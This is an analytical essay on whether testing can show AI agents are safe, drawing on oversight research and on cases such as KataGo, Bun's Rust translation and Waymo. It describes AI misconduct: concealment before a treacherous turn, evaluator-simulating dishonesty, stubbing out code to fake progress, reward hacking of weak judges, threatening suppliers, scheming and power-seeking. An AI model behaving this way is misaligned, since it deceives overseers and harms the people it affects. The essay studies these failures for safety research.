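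Yudkowsky's example is an agent whose goal is to make people smile. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy | When it becomes possible | Smiles, *U* | Value to people, *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do useful work well | From the start | 10 thousand | +10 |
| Tickle people with robot arms | When the agent can control robots | 1 million | −1 |
| Give people heroin | When it understands drugs | 1 billion | −1,000 |
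| Turn all matter within reach into microscopic smiling faces | When it masters molecular engineering | 10⁴⁰ | Everything lost |

At first the agent can get smiles only by doing useful work, and every test goes well. When it gains control of robots, it starts tickling people. The programmers notice and rule out tickling, so the agent goes back to useful work until it learns about heroin. Each repair removes one row from the table and leaves the order of the others unchanged. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent has learned by this point that its programmers rewrite its goal when they dislike the results, so it holds off on using heroin. This makes the story an example of a treacherous turn, but an agent that never concealed anything would also reach the last row.

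The argument works only if some harmful policies score very high. Suppose one policy in a million is a loophole that scores higher than any honest policy. An agent that considers 1,000 policies has about a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole, so tests of that agent would almost certainly miss the problem. An agent that considers ten million policies has a better than 99.99% chance of finding one.

Without such loopholes, having more options can improve the result. Suppose each policy's score is its true value plus an error, and that the value and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. The policy with the highest score then has, on average, a true value of half its score. A wider search therefore tends to find better policies, even though they fall further short of their scores. An imperfect goal leads to disaster only if the most extreme scores come mainly from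 errors. This happens in the smile example because it is much easier to produce smiles artificially than by making people happy.

Testing would reveal the problem if a frozen agent had all the same options in the test as in deployment, and if people could recognise the harm. It would miss the problem if the developer tested a weaker version, or used a simulator that offered only the options its programmers had thought of.

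### Asking the agent

If people can't work out what a policy would do, they could ask the agent, which may know. This helps only if the agent reports what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether developers can train an agent to report its beliefs when they can't check all its answers.

A *causal influence diagram* represents the agent's environment as a graph of facts about the world, the agent's decisions and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. A fact is *latent* if the developers can't observe it. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely. An agent is *robustly capable* if, for any distribution of situations, it chooses the policy that earns the most reward. The developers can choose the reward, the data and the training algorithm, but the reward can't depend directly on anything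 latent. For a question about a latent fact, the best an evaluator can do is reward answers that match its own best guess.

Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. One agent learns to report whether a program is correct, and another learns to report what the engineer would say. Both get perfect scores in training. If a later program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent reports it and the second calls the program correct. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an *evaluation simulator*.

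The first main theorem states that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose reward each time the evaluator was wrong. The second covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training strategy that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may still produce the simulator, because the simulator and the honest agent are both optimal in every training situation.

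The title is stronger than this result. The second theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent this way, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to get one. It formalizes Donald Hobson's point about training an agent in a box.

Several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is in practice. The developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. Dropping these assumptions is unlikely to help the developers. The first theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't directly cover an office agent whose answers lead to payments.

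A training strategy could escape the second theorem in three ways:

- It could favour honest agents over equally capable simulators, for example by penalising the extra computation needed to predict the evaluator. This works only if honesty really does take less computation.
- It could use feedback from inside the network as well as from its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but don't offer a method.
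- It could improve the evaluator until it makes no mistakes on any question that comes up in deployment. Astronomers could at first only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but in 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope.

If the evaluator is good enough, the honest agent and the simulator give the same answers, so it doesn't matter which one the developer has. The capability condition would ensure that the evaluator is good enough, because under it people can judge everything the agent does.

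### Research physics in 2026

People can no longer rely on being better than AI at technical work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert on a problem's topic could typically solve it in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. With web access and no human hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without the web it got 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent attempted the set only once in each setup, so small differences may be due to chance.

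The grading is even more relevant here than the score. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after they were corrected, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Suppose four of the 50 reference answers had been wrong and nobody had rechecked them. An agent that answered everything correctly would have scored 46, while one that reproduced the experts' mistakes would have scored 50. Training on those scores would have rewarded the evaluation simulator, as in the first theorem. The physicists could correct the errors because each problem had a definite numerical answer, which made disagreements obvious and let someone redo the calculation. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, the comparison would not have revealed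 it.

Whether the capability condition holds for these problems depends on whether Astra is compared with individual physicists or with experts as a group. No physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so Astra already has broader expertise than any individual grader. In each specialty, it calculates about as well as the world's experts, or perhaps better. The experts as a group could still judge its answers, though in several cases only after Astra had shown them their own mistakes.

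The problems require known techniques rather than new theories. Chandra and colleagues also found, in their experience, that agents are worse than good researchers at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. They couldn't measure this gap and don't predict that it will last.

### When checking is easier than doing

The most common reply is that people don't need to be as capable as an agent to supervise it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Mathematics provides the best evidence. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution. Other AI proofs use Lean, a computer language in which a small program checks every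 step. A person who trusts that program and understands the statement of the theorem can rely on the result without following the proof. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical training.

When a program comes with a proof that Lean can check, a developer can verify it with almost none of the skill needed to write it, but only against the requirements someone has managed to state. Suppose the developer asks for a payments program with a proof that it never pays the same invoice twice. A program that never pays anybody meets that requirement, and Lean will accept the proof.

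Most work has no such checker. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. The paper's main example of a hard task is judging whether a set of safety experiments shows that a new AI model is safe.

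One argument is that people would miss more errors in an AI agent's research than in a colleague's, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might save a secret test of a model's honesty where the model can read it, in a file whose name reveals its purpose. Later experiments have often corrected bad judgement in science, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". But if a mistaken safety assessment leads to the release of a dangerous agent, there may be no chance to correct it.

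Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, he suggests grading how agents reason instead of whether their conclusions match the grader's. Graders would reward agents for responding sensibly to evidence and identifying important uncertainties, on questions where the graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 from the agents and test whether they rediscover later results. He compares graders to curling sweepers, who steer a moving stone without having to place it on the target.

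The withheld results test ability well, because the answers already exist and the graders' opinions can't change them, but they are weaker evidence of honesty. Clymer accepts that an agent trained this way might learn to make its reasoning *appear* reasonable, and his plan works only if the agents are mostly trying to do the job from the start. Critics replied that the main danger is work whose errors are too subtle to detect, and that an agent can get a good average score while still making an occasional mistake, deliberate or not, that it gets away with.

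### Help for weaker judges

If people can't judge an agent's work on their own, other AI systems could help them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. It could give an editor useful points that human reviewers had missed, as long as the editor could reject its false criticisms.

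Rejecting false alarms gets harder as the supervised agent improves. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers, 980 of them right, and a reviewer judges right and wrong answers with 95% accuracy. The reviewer catches 19 of the 20 errors but also objects to 49 correct answers, so about 72% of the objections are mistaken. A reviewer who learns this may sensibly start to trust the agent over their own judgement, and will then miss the real errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it isn't easy to help human judges who can see the output of an AI system they know is usually right.

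In *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, running experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

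After debate, the share of correct human judgements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a clear improvement, though guessing would give 50%. Combining several people's weighted votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. That adviser argued for the false statement as often as the true one, so the comparison doesn't show that debate is better than an adviser that gives its own best answer.

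Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently. In one arrangement, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. This matters because people can't read millions of debates during training, so AI would have to judge most of them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments on programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate worked better than hearing only from the proposer in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims.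 In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before relying on debate.

Training a model to win debates is a harder test, because the model can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge.

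The success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers noticed this in mathematics, where they could look up the answers. Experiments on assisted judging generally need someone who knows the correct answers. They can therefore show that help lets weak judges catch up with stronger ones, but they can't directly show that it works where every expert would be fooled.

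### Growing in small steps

Developers might never need to judge an agent far beyond them if capability grew gradually. People would supervise a slightly stronger agent, use it to supervise the next, and continue in this way. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated when such a chain helps. They use the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated *G* defeats an opponent rated *H* with probability

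1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer 400 Elo points behind the system it oversees wins one time in eleven. The developer can divide the gap into smaller steps, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

The result depends on whether the job itself favours the overseer. In the table, the final agent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The right-hand column assumes that the rules of the contest give the overseer an extra 600 points at every step.

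| Number of steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 68% |

If the overseer has no advantage, dividing the capability gap into smaller steps makes oversight less likely to succeed, because even an overseer as capable as its opponent wins only half the time. If the overseer has a large advantage, two steps are better than one, but the small risks of failure at each step add up.

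Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models and chose the best number of steps for each. For a 400-point gap, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 9.4% in a role-played escape from an AI company, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses gets 50%. The games are simple and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply to current systems, but they are far below the success rate anyone would accept when failure would be catastrophic.

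The calculation doesn't account for developers noticing a failed step and repairing it. Some researchers expect milder failures with the same causes to appear well before catastrophic ones, which would give people time to understand and correct those causes. Others doubt that every failure of a very capable agent will first appear in a weaker one, or that developers under commercial pressure will correct the cause rather than just suppress the symptom.

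Bowkis and colleagues add that the chain can break unnoticed even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Suppose an agent produces ten safety studies of its successor. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one study would, and the successor may inherit that assumption and use it to assess the next agent. Gradual growth is safest when mistakes are obvious and do little damage. The programmers in Yudkowsky's story saw such a mistake when their agent began tickling people, but they responded only by ruling out tickling.

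## Real tasks measured against the four conditions

How much a developer can trust a test depends heavily on the task. An agent that only proves theorems comes close to meeting all four conditions, while one that runs a business over the internet meets none. Playing Go, translating a large program and driving a taxi lie in between, and each has a long enough record to show which unmet conditions mattered in practice.

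### Proofs in Lean

An agent that searches for proofs in Lean comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Lean's checker accepts or rejects each proof, so if the agent fails 999 times in 1,000, it wastes computing time but nobody believes a false theorem as a result.

The correspondence and capability conditions hardly matter for this task, because the checker verifies every submitted proof, however unfamiliar or hard to follow. Isolation is easy if the agent can only submit proofs. If it can also browse the web or run programs while it looks for ideas, it needs containment like any other agent. Even a correct proof could do harm, for example by containing a fast way to factor large numbers, because much of the world's encryption relies on nobody having one.

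The weak point is the loss condition. The checker compares a proof with a formal statement, and somebody has to write that statement correctly. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Formally, for every number *n* there is a *p* greater than *n* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. If the writer puts "or" instead of "and", the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept a short proof of it. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Lean's mathematical library sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a statement that doesn't exclude zero can be true or false for a reason unrelated to the question.

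Faulty statements are often easier to prove than the intended ones, so they make up a larger share of the statements proved than of those attempted. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are faulty, and the agent can prove all 100 but only 2% of the other 9,900. Lean then accepts 298 proofs, and about a third of them prove the wrong thing. Mathematicians can catch many such errors by reading the statements, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. This is harder when a statement relies on hundreds of definitions, especially if the agent wrote them.

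### Go

Go has exact rules and an exact score, and a program that plays it can only place stones or pass. Training the program also requires no simulator. As Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out, a computer that wins at Go has won the real game, whereas driving a simulated car well is a different and probably easier problem than real driving.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it is bad at Go and loses even to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into a blunder that lets it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. There were good reasons to expect self-play to make KataGo hard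 to exploit. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and in practice self-play tends to expose the easiest weaknesses.

The researchers also tried to defend KataGo. Their first attacker had tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points, so they forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They trained a new attacker against this patched version, and it discovered the ring attack. The new attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games when the patched KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move. Wang and colleagues report that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

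Suppose KataGo had won 10,000 independent games in a row against human professionals. By the rule of three, we could soundly conclude that its chance of losing the next game against such a player was below 0.03%. That bound would not apply to an opponent that practises until it finds a way to win, because the opponent is part of the environment and correspondence fails when the opponent changes. Freezing the policy, which the argument from testing requires, helps an attacker because the target never changes. Secrecy helps only to some extent, since human experts learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

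This hardly matters to someone who just wants a strong practice partner, because they aren't looking for KataGo's blind spots and a lost game does no harm. Whether the same weights meet the conditions can therefore depend on how they are used.

### Translating Bun into Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

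Translating a program into another programming language is unusually well suited to testing because the new program should do what the old one does. Bun's tests don't depend on the language it is written in, so the same tests could be used on both versions. On one version of Linux, they made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the Rust version into the main project only after every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

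That is strong evidence that the translation worked, but 1.4 million is not a valid sample size for the rule of three, because Bun's developers chose the tests and did not sample them randomly from what users do. The agents also kept repairing the code until it passed, so the tests were more like training examples than an independent check.

The translation introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Some came from differences between the tests and real use. For example, Claude left a temporary value in the code that stores long file names, which cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit. Another error came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs assertions in every build of the program, but Rust leaves the kind Claude used out of the builds that users receive. One assertion also ran code that a feature needed,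 so the feature worked in the developers' builds but sometimes broke for users.

Passing the tests was also not exactly what Sumner wanted. The new version fixes 128 bugs that a perfect copy of the old one would have kept. Early on, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Someone who measured only whether the code compiled would have counted these as progress. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

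The agents were also imperfectly isolated, but the damage stayed on the machines used for the work. Some agents undid each other's changes, and the computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times while running the tests. The change was over a million lines long, too much for anyone to read carefully in 11 days, but the translation follows the original closely, so Sumner could compare many passages side by side and use other copies of Claude to look for errors in the rest.

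The best fresh evidence came later. An automated tester ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and according to Sumner barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer outside the project, confirmed this version was in use by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy. These results don't rule out a rare security flaw, which would do much more harm than a wrongly printed letter in a menu.

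### Driving

A taxi has to share the road with people, weather and building works that nobody can list in advance. One way to test it is to drive and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

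*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, which is the rule of three in another form. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

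Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost reached the first figure. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove most of them as a commercial service, so it collected most of the evidence after release.

But those miles don't satisfy the formula, because they include at least one death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, reaching the same confidence requires about 435 million miles. Waymo's figures also combine many software versions and leave out freeways, and its cities have little snow. The company accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately.

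The evidence is much better for more frequent harms. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. In Los Angeles they had no such crashes in 67.1 million miles. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate there at about 0.045 per million miles, compared with 0.15 for human drivers.

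Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate in the same study was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

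One criticism is that these comparisons match new, sensor-equipped cars against the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study that compared its cars with recent models and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. The study answers much of the criticism about old cars, but less of the criticism about distracted drivers.

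Waymo also practises in simulation, where it had driven 20 billion miles by 2021. Understanding AI argued that simulators have the most trouble with people, since simulating a police officer directing traffic would mean reproducing the officer's thinking as well as their movements. The difficulty with police officers has persisted. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

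Even when a simulator can generate rare scenes, its users still have to think of the ones that the agent would mishandle. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can generate scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant, or a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. The company acknowledged that long scenes are harder to keep stable. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,791 cars in April because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. One had entered a flooded road in San Antonio.

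Repairs can fall short in the same way. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an inquiry by the US road safety regulator into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was fully in place. More cars on the road and closer attention may explain some of them, but the update didn't fully solve the problem. The trouble with closed freeway lanes in November also came after an earlier recall for something similar, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers.

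Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeat the same mistake in an unusual situation. A company can learn from such mistakes because a typical crash harms only a few people and the software can change afterwards. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that releasing the cars early might save lives by helping them improve faster, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stopped the industry.

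Learning after release requires good records. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks current data collection is too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary statistics can play down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. For example, a score based on injuries doesn't count a taxi that blocks a street for an hour.

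### Running a business over the internet

The office agent meets none of the conditions if the firm gives it internet access and tells it to increase profits. Suppose it discovers that suppliers lower their prices when it hints that it might post bad reviews. In the simulated company, the suppliers are programs that grant the discount and never react to the threat afterward. The loss function counts the lower price but not the threats. At the real firm, the agent sends ten thousand such messages in an afternoon, more than its reviewers can read, and some suppliers sue while others go out of business. Training the agent on real suppliers could have shown the developer how they react, but the training itself would have done the damage.

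Fixing one problem tends to make another worse. For example, a score based on annual profit captures some of the delayed damage that a weekly score misses, but it produces only one result a year. Even with quarterly scores, 20 good quarters would take five years. If the quarters were independent, the chance of a bad one could still be as high as 14%.

Understanding AI makes a similar argument about simulators. Running a company or negotiating a contract is hard in large part because it requires predicting what other people will do. Waymo's simulator is useful because the company could check it against millions of real miles. A government planning an invasion can't collect data from practice invasions. Business is somewhere in between, because a firm can safely record ordinary sales but can't try out threats on its suppliers.

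The best argument for using such an agent is that firms hire people without testing them in a sealed copy of the economy, even though a new accountant can also lie, misunderstand an instruction or cheat a supplier. This comparison is reassuring for small tasks with ordinary mistakes, but less so for an agent with broad control over a firm's money and messages. People work more slowly than an agent, usually have something to lose, and share much of what their employer takes for granted. One accountant's mistake also isn't repeated in a thousand other firms on the same day.

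### What makes a task fit

A task fits the four conditions best when its rules are closed, a machine can score the result, nobody adapts to the agent, and failures do little damage. Closed rules let developers generate the situations the agent will meet. Machine scoring lets them test it millions of times without relying on reviewers who get tired or make mistakes. If nobody adapts to the agent, the tests stay relevant after release, and if failures do little damage, people can learn from those that remain. Go lacks only one of these features when an opponent studies the program, but that was enough to make KataGo lose nearly every game against such opponents.

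Economically valuable work tends not to meet these conditions. Much of it involves customers, competitors or officials, who change their behaviour when someone else profits from it. Firms also automated many tasks with fixed rules long ago, so those tasks are now cheap. Spreadsheets do the addition that clerks used to do, for example, but firms still pay accountants well to judge which figures to believe. People also pay more for careful work when mistakes are serious, so highly paid tasks are often ones where failure would do a lot of harm.

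There are clear exceptions. Translating Bun was worth about three years of an engineer's time, yet it fitted the conditions fairly well, partly because its developers had already spent years writing tests. Driving lacks closed rules and involves people who react to the car, yet Waymo's injury record is far better than that of human drivers. Most people on the road try to avoid a crash, unlike an opponent in Go, who is trying to win. Tasks with almost no economic value can also fit badly. For example, practising on forms at randomly chosen websites led Claude to send a false tip to the police.

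A single job can also contain both kinds of task. Checking whether an invoice adds up is close to the Lean end of the range, while deciding whether to trust the supplier who sent it is closer to running the business. The table compares the five tasks, each as a whole.

| Task | Isolation | Correspondence | Loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search in Lean | Met if the agent can only submit proofs | Not needed, because the checker examines every proof | Met if the formal statement matches what people meant | Not needed to check a proof |
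| Go | Met | Fails when an opponent searches for weaknesses | Met by the rules of the game | Exceeded, but anyone can see who won |
| Translating Bun | Mostly met, with damage confined to the work machines | Partly met, since real projects went beyond the tests | Partly met, since passing every test still left errors | Partly met, since people could understand the code but not read all of it |
| Driving | Met in simulation but not on public roads | Partly met, with gaps such as floods, closed lanes and police signals | Mostly met for injuries, less so for traffic disruption | Mostly met, since people can judge driving |
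| Running a business online | Fails if the agent trains on real people and live systems | Fails, because people react and adapt | Fails, because profit leaves out much of the harm | Fails when the agent acts faster or more widely than people can check |

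## What can stand in for a missing condition

Firms will want agents for work that meets none of the four conditions, such as running a business online. Several researchers have proposed ways to do without one condition, usually correspondence. Each proposal relies on another assumption instead, and some of these assumptions have much stronger evidence than others.

### A friend with a gun

Carlsmith does not assume correspondence. He calls a situation a *dangerous input* if it gives an AI an option with a real chance of permanently taking control from humanity, and a *safe input* if it doesn't. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, which always differ from dangerous ones at least in lacking such an option. If the agent takes the option, nobody can retrain it. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers face the problem again with each new agent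 and each new kind of dangerous input, though one success would be some evidence that their method works.

The problem may still be solvable. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, Carlsmith said he could hand his friend Bob a gun and be confident of surviving, even though Bob has never had a gun he could use to shoot Carlsmith. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first attempt, after many other tests. Carlsmith argued in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an agent's motives needn't closely resemble a person's, because the agent only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.

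Carlsmith trusts Bob because of how Bob has behaved, how people in general behave, and the fact that Bob would rather not go to prison. Much of this evidence comes from other people, many of whom have had the chance to kill a friend. There is no such record for AI systems that could take over the world. Carlsmith lists five difficulties that make it harder to build up comparable evidence:

- Developers may be unable to judge the agent's behaviour even on safe inputs, for example if it takes a great many complicated actions in a field they don't understand.
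- They may see that the agent misbehaves but not know how to make it stop. Developers have long had this trouble with prompts that trick models into giving forbidden answers.
- They may lack the right safe inputs. A task that takes many months supplies few training examples, and nobody can show the agent a world in which someone has really cured cancer. Safe inputs also become scarcer as agents improve, because a very persuasive agent could be dangerous in any long conversation.
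- The agent may be working against them. Nuclear engineers have a hard job, but a reactor doesn't try to mislead them.
- Nobody fully understands how the agent thinks, and a superhuman agent may use concepts that people can't learn.

He considers an agent that works against its developers probably the most worrying of these.

### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith's answer has four steps:

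1. Get the agent to follow instructions on the safe inputs that developers can test, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure that the agent isn't faking good behaviour to mislead them about what it will do on dangerous inputs.
3. Learn enough about how agents generalise to be confident that it will keep following instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

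The first step is close to the loss condition, but applies only to the test. Carlsmith thinks some error is tolerable here, because an agent rewarded in training for cheating on a task won't necessarily try to take over the world. He finds the fourth step comparatively easy, since sabotage and escape plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest, because an agent that is good at pretending to be safe behaves just like a safe one. Researchers can study the components of scheming separately, or build models that scheme and practise on those. They can also give an agent a fake opportunity to seize power and see whether the agent takes it. If agents reliably believed these fake opportunities were real, developers could test their response to dangerous inputs without the danger, but Carlsmith doesn't count on fooling an agent smarter than its testers.

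He illustrates the third step with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Suppose an agent could do almost any task better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, and developers train it not to. They have no Dolphins fans to test it with, but they can leave fans of the Jets, Patriots and Bills out of the training and check that the agent still ignores the button when it meets them. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, it will very probably ignore the button with Dolphins fans too.

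A real chance to seize power may differ from every safe case more than Dolphins fans differ from Jets fans. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to avoid making an agent more capable while they are exposing it to dangerous inputs. It is easier to predict what a kind person will do with a new opportunity than what they will do after taking an untested drug that makes them more intelligent.

The plan replaces correspondence with a science that can predict how agents behave in new kinds of situation. That science hardly exists yet, though developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun an agent on huge numbers of safe inputs after every change in its training. Such predictions can still go badly wrong, as when Mythos 5's answers about harming real people poorly predicted what it did. Carlsmith calls his four steps a way of dividing up the problem and doubts that they even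 count as a plan.

### Retraining after release

Paul Christiano's proposal in *Low stakes alignment* requires neither correspondence nor a frozen policy. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average performance over a long period matters, and that period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. If thieves invent a kind of forgery that nobody foresaw, the office agent pays a few of the forgeries, the developer retrains it on them, and it stops paying them.

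Let ρ be the most that one decision can gain or lose, assuming good behaviour afterwards. Let *k* be the number of decisions that go by before the agent has learned from any given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the agent's total result to fall short of a well-aligned agent's by at most a constant times

ρ*k*√*T*.

Suppose the office agent can lose at most $100 in one decision and *k* is 100. Ignoring the constant, the limit after a million decisions is 100 × 100 × 1,000 = $10 million, or $10 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the limit per decision falls to $1. If a single decision could lose $10 million, the limit per decision after 100 million decisions would still be $100,000, which is too high to be useful.

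The argument for the bound replaces the agent's decisions, one at a time, with those of a well-aligned agent and adds up the gains. A perfect objective would measure exactly these gains, so training on it would directly reduce the total shortfall. Mathematicians have proved a √*T* limit for *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, but Christiano argues informally that a similar limit should still hold if training can find a good agent about as easily as a bad one. He says the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this.

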